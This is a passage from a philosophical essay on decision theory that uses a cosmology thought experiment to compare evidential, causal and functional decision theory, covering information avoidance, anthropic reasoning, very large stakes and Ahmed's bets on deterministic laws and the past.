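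Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the chooser already has a graph showing what depends on her output. They say that working out how to obtain such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT could find out what she needs to know. So FDT doesn't itself establish that the number of universes is independent of her output. She has to put that into the graph, based on a judgement that seems obvious but that no formal theory supports.

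She may not need impossible suppositions to reach the same pair of choices. Schwarz asks why a follower of FDT doesn't just suppose that she is the kind of person who would choose a certain act, which could have been true. If she had been a one-boxer before the scan, the predictor would have filled the box, but if she had been a giver, there would have been just as many universes. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of CDT that works in much this way. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and the graph it uses could come from an experiment that assigned decision rules to people at random. It differs from FDT when two people with identical procedures must each decide whether to cooperate, because changing one person's rule has no causal effect on the other's. The cosmology case has no second person with the same procedure, so a one-boxer can keep her money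 there without first solving the problem of counterpossibles.

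## Learning which theory is true before choosing

So far, the chooser has had to decide without knowing which cosmology is true. If a follower of EDT who would have given her money away could find out first, she would keep it instead. On certain assumptions, she should even pay not to find out.

### Inference in both directions

Suppose astronomers build an instrument that gives the right answer three times in four, whichever theory is true. If its reading favours a single universe, the probability of a single universe rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and an onlooker's probability that the chooser will give rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If she then gives, the probability of a single universe rises again, to 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.55, or about 0.82. If she keeps her money, it falls to 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.45, or about 0.67.

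Under EDT, she has a reason to give because of what giving would indicate. The gap of 0.15 between those two probabilities is worth about 3 units, and she loses only 1 by giving. The forecast of how likely she is to give isn't itself a reason to do so.

Once a follower of EDT knows which theory is true, giving can't be further evidence about it, so she keeps her money whichever theory it is. An onlooker who heard that there was one universe and forecast a 60 percent chance that she would give would be wrong, so the figures of 0.6 and 0.4 can't apply to followers of EDT who know which theory is true.

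### What ignorance is worth

Now let her learn the true theory for free before she chooses. She knows that she will keep her money afterwards, so the values under EDT are

Learn first, then keep: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

Stay ignorant and give: 11, as before

A follower of EDT should turn down the offer, and she should pay up to 1 unit if that is the only way to avoid hearing the answer. A follower of CDT keeps her money with or without the information, so she would pay nothing to get or avoid it.

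The calculation assumes that the chooser expects to go on following EDT, has no curiosity to satisfy and cannot commit herself in advance to giving. It also assumes that looking is not itself evidence about the theory, so the first line uses a probability of 0.5. If curious people were more common in a single universe, so that looking raised the probability of a single universe above 0.55, learning would be worth more than 11 and she should look. If instead keeping the money were a sign of a multiverse even among people who knew the answer, looking would be evidence of a multiverse, because she knows that she would keep her money afterwards. The probability of a single universe, given that she looks, would then be 0.4. Learning would be worth only 8, and she should pay up to 3 units to avoid it.

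She has no reason to avoid weaker evidence, such as a reading from the astronomers' instrument. She would give after either reading, so she expects the same outcome whether or not she looks. With these numbers, only evidence that leaves her more than about 93.5 percent sure of one theory would change what she does.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for evidentialists who rely on self-knowledge. If noticing an urge screens off the correlation, the chooser will keep her money whether or not she finds the urge in herself. Before she checks, checking is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10, while giving without checking is worth 11. So under EDT she should avoid the introspection that would make EDT agree with CDT. Skyrms raises a similar objection to ratifiability in *The Value of Knowledge*, pointing out that a follower of EDT may expect to do worse by using the information her own deliberation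 produces. A defender can answer that people can't help noticing their urges, but this is more plausible for strong urges than for faint ones that take effort to detect.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that deciding after a free observation never has a lower expected value than deciding immediately, and has a higher one if the observation might change the decision. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

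Write *e* for a possible result of the observation and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of act *a* given that result. The two values are

Decide now = the maximum, over acts *a*, of the sum over results *e* of P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

Look first = the sum, over results *e*, of P(*e*) × the maximum over acts *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)

A person who looks before deciding can choose the best act for each possible result, instead of having to choose a single act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax system on the whole country or give each state the system that suits it best. The second approach does at least as well in every state, and therefore overall.

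The proof uses the same P(*e*) in both lines. EDT doesn't, because how likely she is to be in a single universe depends on what she does:

| Probability of one universe | Learn first, then keep | Stay ignorant and give |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both calculations | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 in both calculations | 12 | 11 |
| 0.5 if she learns, 0.6 if she gives in ignorance (EDT) | 10 | 11 |

Learning is better by 1 unit in the first two rows, as the theorem requires. In the third row, the extra probability of a single universe adds 2 units to the value of giving and reverses the result. The online post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* identifies the condition that EDT can violate, which is that each answer must be as likely given that you look as it is given that you perform any one of the acts without looking.

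Skyrms shows the same failure in Newcomb's problem. The experimenter offers to let the player look under the opaque box and warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. A follower of EDT knows that she would take both boxes whatever she saw. People who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so she declines to look.

### Whether causal decision theory also avoids information

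Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for CDT if the information is free and tells the person only about the state of the world, without changing what she expects each act to bring about in a given state. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes the argument and offers cases where a follower of CDT should also prefer ignorance.

In one case, a player must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already predicted whether she will look. If the prediction was that she would, the black box contains $1. If it was that she wouldn't, the white box contains $2. The other box is empty. The player starts out thinking the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which she now values at 0.5 × $2 = $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor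 foresaw it and take the black box, which she now values at only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. She should therefore prefer not to look. The weather is irrelevant, but looking is a problem because she also learns that she looked, which changes the box she takes.

In another case, a psychologist has put $1 in the box she thinks a player with no evidence would choose. The player trusts her completely. A bystander then offers the player a note naming the box with the money, and the player is 90 percent confident that the note is right. Choosing without the note is worth $1, but a player who reads it will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

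So a follower of CDT may also pay to avoid free information, though never in the cosmology case, where keeping the money is better whatever she believes. Ahmed and Salow go further and deny that "look before you leap" is a platitude. They imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer who can tell its position at a glance only to within one step either way. She can pay 60 cents to bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and she gets $1 if she is right. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so she bets on even and loses. If it is at an even position, she bets on odd and loses. She would do better not to look. This result doesn't depend on EDT or on a predictor, but it does depend on the disputed view that people cannot always tell exactly what their evidence is.

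Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with the principle that a rational person will make her act *depend* on the answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. Learning the answer is usually, but not always, a way of doing this. An evidentialist could use this principle to defend herself. Suppose the chooser could program a machine to detect the true cosmology and then give or keep her money on her behalf. She would have no reason to refuse the machine, because she could set it to give in both cases. She objects only to hearing the answer herself, because she would then keep the money. This makes her look less afraid of the truth, but a critic will notice that her preferred setting costs her 1 unit in either cosmology.

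### Paying for good news

Isaacs and Levinstein think it is only mildly embarrassing for EDT if a Newcomb player pays $1 not to see inside the opaque box. She is protecting herself from a later choice that she now considers worse, and she wouldn't need to pay if she could commit to taking one box. The chooser who pays not to learn the cosmology has the same excuse. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore devised a case called Torture, in which the payment affects no later choice.

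John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. He first spends two rounds in a cell with a light. In each round, the light is green with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads and red with probability 0.9 if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it shows red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

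John now sees a red light. Given that he doesn't pay, his probability of torture should be 0.9. Given that he pays, he may already be in the second round, where he has rigged the light and it provides no evidence. That possibility lowers the probability of torture, to about 0.867 in the most careful version of the case. A follower of EDT who dreads torture enough will therefore pay, although paying has no effect on the coin. Under both CDT and functional decision theory (FDT), he should keep the dollar.

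The captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't; those who pay just see more red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein compare them to migraine sufferers who pay a forecasting company to send extra false alarms, so that each alarm is less bad news. In their view, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument also works against EDT in John's case, because people who pay end up no safer and a little poorer. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because the correlation that matters is between John's choices in the two rounds, and no urge he notices would screen it off.

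Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, explains the appeal of such payments with a simpler example. Two boxes each hold $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right one. Under EDT, taking the left box is worth $90 more, so you should pay up to $90 to take it. A friend who could see inside would think you were wasting money, whichever amount was there. Gallow argues that you control how confident you should be that the boxes hold $100, and that you confuse this with controlling what they hold. Similarly, a chooser who can affect whether she should assign a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 to there being a single universe may feel that she has some control over how many universes there are.

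One evidentialist reply to the Torture case appeals to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the rule that evidence about your own place in the world should not change your opinion of what the world is like. Under this rule, John learns from the light only that he sees red at least once, so his probability of torture is about 0.84 whether or not he pays. Most philosophers reject the rule. Isaacs and Levinstein also avoid it by adding a second coin toss that makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so that John never has the same experience twice. The 0.867 figure comes from this version.

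Requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably also stop John from paying. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this requirement sometimes rules out every option, and that they are arguing against the classic form of EDT.

Arif Ahmed replies that a theory deserves comparison with an ostrich only if it recommends manipulating your beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend this. A pill that made the chooser certain of a single universe would be worthless to her, because by her present standards taking it is no evidence that there is only one. Isaacs and Levinstein accept the point about the pill but insist that John's payment is foolish whatever we call it. That seems right, and the same criticism applies to giving the money away in the cosmology case, since that too provides only news and no later choice justifies it. But the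 evidentialist has a better defence in the cosmology case than in John's, because the chooser may be able to notice the influence on her before she acts.

### Whether a deliberator can predict her own choice

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that the chooser should have no act credence, and so no probability for giving, while she is still making up her mind. Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction".

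Spohn's main argument is that a person's credences about her own acts play no role in her choice, because she chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. He also argued that nobody could measure these credences with bets, as Rabinowicz explains in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Imagine a diner who prefers white wine to red by 3 units. She should take a bet that costs 96 units and pays 100 if she orders red, and then order red, because the net gain of 4 outweighs her preference. She should refuse a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if she orders red, even though its odds are much better. Her willingness to bet depends only on whether the net gain outweighs her preference, so it doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to order red.

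Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues as follows:

1. A useful credence is one that sets the price a person would pay for a bet.
2. If she prefers one act to another, she can bet on the act she prefers and then perform it. She should therefore pay any price up to the full prize.
3. Her credence in the preferred act must then be 1, and she must be certain that she will perform it.
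4. An act she is certain not to perform is not a live option for her.
5. So the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out.

Levi avoids this conclusion by rejecting act credences that guide bets. A deliberator can coherently have act credences that don't guide bets, but Levi calls these a "useless epiphenomenon".

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the link between credences and betting prices. Someone who is almost sure he will fall asleep tonight would be much less sure if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. A bet on your own choice likewise interferes with the credence it is supposed to measure. Hájek also denies that a rational person has to be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she were certain, she might still be working out which option was rational.

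Act credences also seem ordinary. A diner studying the menu can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port. If deliberation removed such opinions, she would lose them when she picked up the menu, despite having learned nothing to justify losing them, and regain them when she ordered.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, also accepts act credences but thinks they differ from other predictions. He thinks a deliberator's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the causes of her act that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. On this view, a chooser who hears that people in a single universe give 60 percent of the time may disregard the figure when she asks what she will do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree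 about words, because Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. Another post, *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers the different claim that nobody, including an observer, can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random.

### The cosmology case without act credences

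A ban on act credences would also affect the chooser's opinions about cosmology. Hájek points out that a man who believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq can't say how likely she is to worry without also saying how likely he is to go. The same applies to weaker correlations. In the cosmology case,

P(one) = 0.6 × P(give) + 0.4 × P(keep)

so a probability of exactly 0.5 for a single universe commits the chooser to an act credence of 0.5. Under a ban, she can say only that the probability of a single universe is between 0.4 and 0.6. Rabinowicz shows that leaving out the starting probability doesn't solve the problem. If she knows how likely each theory is given each act, and how likely each act is given each theory, those figures are enough to determine her act credence, which again comes out at 0.5.

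She can apply either rule without that number. Under CDT, keeping is better by 1 unit at every probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Under EDT, she needs only the probability of a single universe given each act, and Rabinowicz argues that an evidentialist can treat such conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from credences about which act one will choose. Giving is still worth 11 and keeping 8. Learning the answer first is still worth 10, because that figure depends on the probability of a single universe given that she looks.

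The original calculation used Bayes' theorem to derive those conditional probabilities from her opinion about the two theories and a forecast of her own choice under each. Under a ban on such forecasts, she could not derive them this way and would have to take them from someone else, such as an onlooker who is free to predict her.

Levi goes further and concludes that Newcomb problems are not proper decision problems, so they cannot show a conflict between EDT and CDT. Joyce holds that they are real decisions and count against EDT. Levi's conclusion looks too strong for the cosmology case. He still allows a chooser to use the probabilities of consequences given each option, so if she trusts the onlooker's figures, she can apply EDT. She also still has to decide what to do with her money.

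## Theories about the size of the universe, and very large stakes

The inventor of the cosmology case thinks it shows that EDT is presumptuous. In the inventor's view, a follower of EDT either believes that her decision creates or destroys a multiverse or at least reasons as though it did, so a single thought seems to affect astronomical stakes. The inventor adds that the problem is not far-fetched, because physics shapes our brains and different physical theories could plausibly lead people to choose differently.

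She thinks there would be just as many universes if she kept her money, so it is a mistake to call her beliefs presumptuous. She claims only that her giving is evidence about how many universes there are, and that evidence may be very weak. Suppose she initially thinks a single universe and a multiverse equally likely, and would give with probability 0.501 in a single universe and 0.499 in a multiverse. Giving then raises her probability of a single universe from 0.5 to 0.501. An onlooker who started with the same probabilities and saw her give should make the same change, and it would not be presumptuous to do so.

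It is harder to deny that she reasons as though she had influence. If a machine could raise the chance of a single universe from 0.499 to 0.501, she would pay as much to use it as she pays for the news. But EDT treats news and influence alike whatever the stake, even if it is only £10. So this objection adds nothing to the older complaint about managing the news unless very large stakes cause a separate problem.

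### Weak correlations and large stakes

If P(one | give) is 0.501 and P(one | keep) is 0.499, the difference is 0.002, so under EDT she should give once the stake is more than 500 times the cost. If the influence were ten times weaker, the threshold would be 5,000 times the cost. For any fixed correlation, however weak, some stake is large enough to outweigh the cost.

Being nearly sure which theory is true only raises the threshold. If she starts at 0.99 for a single universe, the threshold is about 12,600. Doubt about the direction of the influence also raises it. Suppose she is 51 percent confident that a single universe makes people slightly more generous, and 49 percent confident that it makes them less generous by the same amount. The gap shrinks to 0.00004 and the threshold rises to 25,000. Nobody knows whether cosmology would make people more or less generous, so a real follower of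 EDT who cared enough about the number of universes could give away everything she owns on a hunch about the direction.

With infinite stakes, there is no threshold. Ordinary arithmetic can't rank the two acts, but hyperreal numbers include infinite quantities that obey the usual rules. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues point out in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that one can multiply these numbers by probabilities. If H is an infinite stake, EDT favours giving by 0.002 × H − 1, which is infinite, while CDT still favours keeping by 1. Under EDT, she should then give up anything of finite value, however slight the correlation.

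Another method compares infinite worlds by adding up the value in larger and larger regions around some starting point. One world is better than another if its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. This requires the two worlds to contain the same locations. A single universe and a multiverse do not, so it is unclear whether the method could rank them.

### Whether unbounded value is to blame

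Very large stakes can also dominate decisions under CDT when a choice causally affects the outcome. Suppose a donation would raise humanity's chance of surviving some disaster from 0.499 to 0.501. Under CDT, someone should donate if survival is worth more than 500 times the money, and most people would approve. But she should also give up everything she has for a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a sufficiently wonderful result, which many people find absurd. CDT and EDT both maximise expected value, so under either theory a large enough stake can make up for any fixed nonzero probability, however small, unless there is a limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

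One remedy is to impose such a limit. If no cosmic difference can matter to the chooser more than 400 times as much as her money, a gap of 0.002 is worth at most 0.8 times as much as the money, so she keeps it. Ordinary risk aversion isn't enough, because a large enough cosmic difference would still outweigh the money. If her utility is the square root of an outcome's value, measured from the worst outcome, the threshold rises from 500 to about 63,000.

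Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, points out that someone who adopts a limit may have to turn down a substantial chance of an infinite gain to get a finite benefit. Wilkinson thinks most people would find the consequences of such a view deeply troubling.

Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. This would deal with the one-in-a-trillion gamble but not with the cosmology case, where each theory has a probability of about one half. In that case the chooser would have to ignore small *differences* in probability, which can add up. A person who ignored every difference of 0.001 would turn down each of 500 donations that together raised humanity's chance of survival from 0.25 to 0.75.

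Large stakes are a problem for causal decision theory as well as EDT, but EDT faces it more often. People can cause very little on a cosmic scale and cannot affect the number of universes at all, but almost anything they do might be weak evidence about that number. Evidentialists therefore have a stronger reason than causal theorists to put some limit on value.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The charge of presumptuousness recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the year 2100, physicists have two candidates left for a theory of everything. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The evidence favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion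 times more likely.

The philosopher relies on the *Self-Indication Assumption*, according to which your own existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. Her presumption differs from the chooser's because she changes her beliefs enormously without looking at the world, whereas the chooser changes hers very slightly, in response to an act that physics does influence, and then gives something up for the sake of that change. EDT plays no part in the philosopher's reasoning because she isn't choosing anything.

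The way a person counts observers can still affect which choice is best under EDT. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, distinguish between *third-person* probabilities, which a theory assigns to whole universes as seen from outside, and *first-person* probabilities, which concern what a particular observer should expect. They argue that an observer should calculate first-person probabilities as if she were picked at random from everyone the theory predicts who has the same beliefs about herself and her surroundings. For example, suppose a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one such person, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe with two such people, only one of whom is about to have a heart attack. On their view, she should put her own risk at 3/5.

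This matters because a multiverse might contain many people in the chooser's position. Suppose it contains 1,000, and a single universe contains one. With the original probabilities of giving, 0.6 in a single universe and 0.4 in a multiverse, the first-person approach uses 0.4 for a multiverse, but the probability that *somebody* in her position gives there is almost 1.

A rival approach, the minimal rule that DiGiovanni sets out in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, does use that second probability. Under this rule, an observation rules out only the worlds in which nobody makes it. The table assumes the two theories were equally likely before she took her own existence into account.

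| How she counts observers | P(one) before choosing | P(one) if she gives | P(one) if she keeps | EDT with a stake of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Indication Assumption | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | Keep |
| First-person probabilities | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Give |
| Minimal rule | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.286 | Give |

Someone who reasons like the presumptuous philosopher is therefore *less* likely to give her money away. She is already almost certain that she lives in a multiverse, so her choice gives her little evidence about whether she does. If the multiverse contained infinitely many people like her, she would be certain that she lives in one and would keep her money at any finite stake.

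Azhar and colleagues also weight universes by the number of matching observers, but only when working out what a single theory predicts. They don't favour a theory for predicting more observers, so they reject the philosopher's conclusion.

### Adam and Eve

In other thought experiments, a choice seems to be evidence of something improbable because of how observers are counted. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* explores what follows if you reason as though you were a random sample from all observers, past, present and future.

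Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a probability of one in ten thousand. If no deer comes, they will be the first two of, say, 2 billion people, and a random person has only a one in a billion chance of being that early. If a deer does come, they will be the only two people ever, so their position is unremarkable. Adam should therefore compare 0.0001 × 1 with 0.9999 × 0.000000001, which makes him about 99.999 percent sure that a deer will come, so he waits for it instead of hunting.

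Bostrom denies that this gives Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution is evidence that a deer will come, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain. An outsider who didn't count as one of the observers would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. People alive today know that Adam had descendants, so they can say that if he had tried this, no deer would have come. Adam has reasoned correctly from his evidence, but that evidence is misleading.

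People might conceivably carry out a second example. A powerful and stable world government, UN++, learns that a gamma-ray burst has a 90 percent chance of damaging human settlements. It resolves that, if the burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live by 1,000. By the same reasoning as Adam's, the probability of a burst falls to about 0.9 percent. Bostrom concludes that non-causal decision theories would recommend the plan if the burst were bad enough. CDT would reject it, unless a long run of such successes would count as causation. In that case, the government should do whatever it initially expects it will do.

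These cases resemble the cosmology case, but no common cause links Adam's resolution to the deer, so the tickle defence can't help him. The correlation depends on a rule for counting observers and on the fact that his choice will cause him to have billions of descendants if no deer comes.

Adam can avoid expecting the deer by adopting the Self-Indication Assumption, which raises the probability of a future with more people. Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* shows that this increase exactly cancels the reduction that comes from Adam being so early. Adam should then give the deer a probability of one in ten thousand, but he also has to agree with the presumptuous philosopher. Bostrom prefers that you count yourself a random sample from a class of observers that can vary from case to case. In the cosmology case, the chooser's brain responds to physics whichever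 rule she adopts, and an onlooker can agree with her about what her choice indicates.

Some philosophers think the trouble comes from combining EDT with rules like these, because doing so seems to count the same people twice. In a standard example, scientists toss a coin and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, the second time with no memory of the first. Before the experiment, she accepts a bet that wins just over $15 on heads and loses just under $15 on tails. At each waking, they offer her another bet, which loses just under $20 on heads and wins just over $5 on tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should now think tails twice as likely as heads. Under EDT, she should also count the $5 twice if the coin landed tails, since she will make the same choice both times. So she accepts each time and ends up about $5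 poorer however the coin landed.

DiGiovanni replies that Beauty could commit herself in advance to taking only the first bet. If she hasn't, she should act on what she believes when she wakes. DiGiovanni also argues that working well with a particular decision theory is not a good reason to choose a rule for forming beliefs. The alleged double counting depends on Beauty following EDT and caring about the winnings at both wakings, and neither seems relevant to how the coin landed. This second point is persuasive, because it would be strange if the probability of a multiverse depended on how generous the chooser was.

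DiGiovanni grants that managing the news in this way is counterintuitive, but regards it as structurally similar to the smoking lesion and is willing to accept both. DiGiovanni answers the complaint that such cases might really arise by saying that whether a principle of choice is correct shouldn't depend on how realistic its odd implications are. An evidentialist could give the same answer to the inventor of the cosmology case.

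### What similar people do elsewhere

If the universe is very large, a choice can also be evidence about what similar people do in other parts of it. This differs from evidence about which theory is true, because someone who already knew the correct cosmology could still learn from her choice how people like her tend to choose.

MacAskill and colleagues use this to argue that altruists who are unsure about decision theory should usually follow EDT. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box contains a single dose of a life-saving cure, and the other contains ten doses if a predictor foresaw that you would take only that box. If the predictor is 99 percent reliable, EDT favours taking one box by 8.8 lives and CDT favours taking both by one life. If you give EDT a credence of only 1 percent and weight the stakes under each theory by your credence in it, you should still take one box when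 the stakes under EDT are at least 11.25 times as high. They reach that level if 1,025 other people face the same problem and your taking one box is evidence that each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to do so. The stakes under CDT stay the same because your choice does not influence those people.

In the cosmology case, similar people have the opposite effect. A thousand other givers don't make the good news a thousand times better, because there is only one fact about how many universes there are, but each of them loses money. Suppose 1,025 other people face her choice under either theory, her giving makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to give, and she cares about their losses as much as her own. Giving then costs 11.25 units instead of 1, and the threshold for the stake rises from 500 to 5,625.

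The part of the argument about uncertainty still applies to her, even if nobody else is like her. With a gap of 0.002 and a credence of 1 percent in EDT, she should give once the stake is more than 50,000 times the cost. So if weighing the theories this way is right, someone almost sure that EDT is false can still end up making the supposedly presumptuous choice. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people should hedge like this. If you should be uncertain about decision theories, you should presumably also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end.

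Wilkinson instead concludes from the existence of similar people that evidentialists can't be risk-averse in moral decisions. Suppose you can save one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. A cautious person would save the one. But if your choice is evidence that very many others will choose the same way, you are in effect choosing between two policies for all of them. Over enough independent gambles, the average number of people saved per gamble will almost certainly be close to 38/37, slightly more than one. With infinitely many people like you, the gamble is practically guaranteed to do better overall, so even someone who hates risk should take it.

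The tickle defence does little to rebut this argument. Similar people resemble you both in what they desire and in how they respond to their desires, so your choice gives you evidence about them that your desires alone did not.

Wilkinson's argument doesn't apply to the chooser's hopes about the cosmos, because it relies on bad luck in one place being offset by good luck in another. Wilkinson allows the outcomes of different people's choices to be correlated, provided the correlation approaches zero as the distance between those people grows. But the number of universes is the same for everyone, however far apart they are. An evidentialist can therefore still be risk-averse about which cosmology is true, even if she must be risk-neutral when rescuing people.

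## Bets on deterministic laws and on the past

Most of the problems so far affect followers of EDT, who pay to avoid information and give up money for weak evidence. Followers of CDT have problems too when the laws of nature influence a choice more than slightly. Arif Ahmed has devised two bets for people who believe that the laws and the past together entail whatever they choose.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, defines deterministic laws by comparing possible worlds. If two worlds both obey the same deterministic laws perfectly, they are either exactly alike throughout all of time or not exactly alike through any stretch of it, so they can't share a past and then diverge.

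Ahmed's bets assume that people still make choices under deterministic laws. Compatibilism, or soft determinism, is the view that freedom and determinism can go together. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed needs only a modest version of it, on which it makes sense for a person to deliberate, and to use a decision theory to guide her choice, even though the past already settles what she will do. This seems reasonable, since a diner who believes in determinism still has to decide what to order.

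A causal theorist could reject the assumption and offer such people no advice. Ahmed (2013), in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, argues that CDT can avoid the problem posed by the bet on the laws only through a change that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true. That would be a major drawback, because any evidence for determinism would then be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us.

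### Betting on the Past

Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Both are bets on P, and Bet 1 has much better odds. Suzie is certain that determinism is true and that she can't affect the past.

A follower of CDT takes Bet 1, because it is $9 better whether or not P is true. Kment calculates that if *p* is her probability for P, Bet 1 is worth 11*p* − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11*p* − 10.

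But Suzie also knows how each bet will turn out. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. EDT therefore values Bet 2 at $1 and Bet 1 at −$1. A bookmaker could win $1 from a follower of CDT each time he offered these bets. Kment agrees with Ahmed that Suzie should take Bet 2, and compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

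One might object that the table is misleading because Suzie can't win or lose $10. Without those two outcomes, Bet 2 is plainly better, and even a follower of CDT should take it. Ahmed answers that CDT doesn't allow us to delete them. Before she decides, Suzie thinks P may be true. If it is, the past would still have been the same had she taken Bet 1, and she would have won $10. Her probability of winning $10 *on the supposition* that she takes Bet 1 is therefore her probability for P, which is above zero.

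Another objection is that this is just Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, answers for the causal theorist that someone who takes Bet 1 will lose a dollar but, since P is false, would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2.

Ahmed sees two differences between this case and Newcomb's problem. First, many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor can't be wrong, but everyone Ahmed asked, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them insisted that CDT must recommend it. Second, Newcomb's problem requires belief in a far-fetched predictor, while many sensible people believe in determinism.

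Not everyone shares the intuition. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz considers a version in which a person strongly wants P to be true but also likes raising her hand, and raising it is incompatible with P if determinism holds. P is in effect a prediction that she will lower her hand. She would welcome the news that P is true, but she has no control over whether it is, so Schwarz is inclined to say that she should raise her hand. A committed two-boxer can therefore accept CDT's advice about the past, although this is harder when the advice leads to a sure loss of money.

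### What P has to mean

Some of the appeal of Bet 2 may come from the wording of P. If P says that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, then P implies that she takes Bet 2. Schwarz points out that she can make P false by taking Bet 1. P is then within her control, so a follower of CDT should take Bet 2 after all.

Ahmed therefore defines P more precisely, as a claim only about the state of the world on a particular date, such as Christmas Day, 10 million BC. The claim is that this state, combined with the laws of the actual world, entails that Suzie takes Bet 2. P can be true in a possible world where she takes Bet 1, if that world has a past state that fits this description but different laws.

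Schwarz finds a new ambiguity in the phrase "the actual world". A bet that everything is just as it actually is sounds impossible to lose. But if you had bet against it, your bet would have been different, so you would apparently have won. CDT then seems to advise betting against a truism, because the sentence expresses one proposition when we ask whether it is true and another when we ask what would have happened otherwise. To avoid this, P should name a particular system of laws or list the past states that count.

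For the two theories to disagree, Suzie's payoff must also depend on the ancient past itself. If Billy works out whether P is true by watching which bet she takes, her winnings depend on her act, and CDT recommends Bet 2. People who picture Billy paying out on the spot may be responding to this different bet.

### What would have happened otherwise

CDT requires Suzie to consider what would happen if she took a bet she doesn't take. Under determinism, either the laws or the distant past would then have been different. But Gallow (2022) observes in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that we would ordinarily deny that either would have been.

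Lewis keeps the past fixed and lets the laws differ. He argues from how people usually talk. In an example he discusses, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this a backtracking argument. He thinks we accept such arguments in special contexts but soon return to our usual assumption, on which Jim would have overcome his pride and Jack would have refused.

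On this standard way of speaking, we can test the claim "if A had happened, C would have happened" as follows:

1. Keep the actual past until shortly before the time of A.
2. Change only as much as it takes for A to happen.
3. Let everything afterwards follow the actual laws.
4. See whether C happens.

The second step allows for a short transition because some acts require earlier changes. If a match is lying still a foot from its box, nobody could have struck it at that instant without first moving it. Lewis thinks the recipe is too rigid to cover every such claim, since it can't handle suppositions about time travel or different laws of gravity, but it works for ordinary acts.

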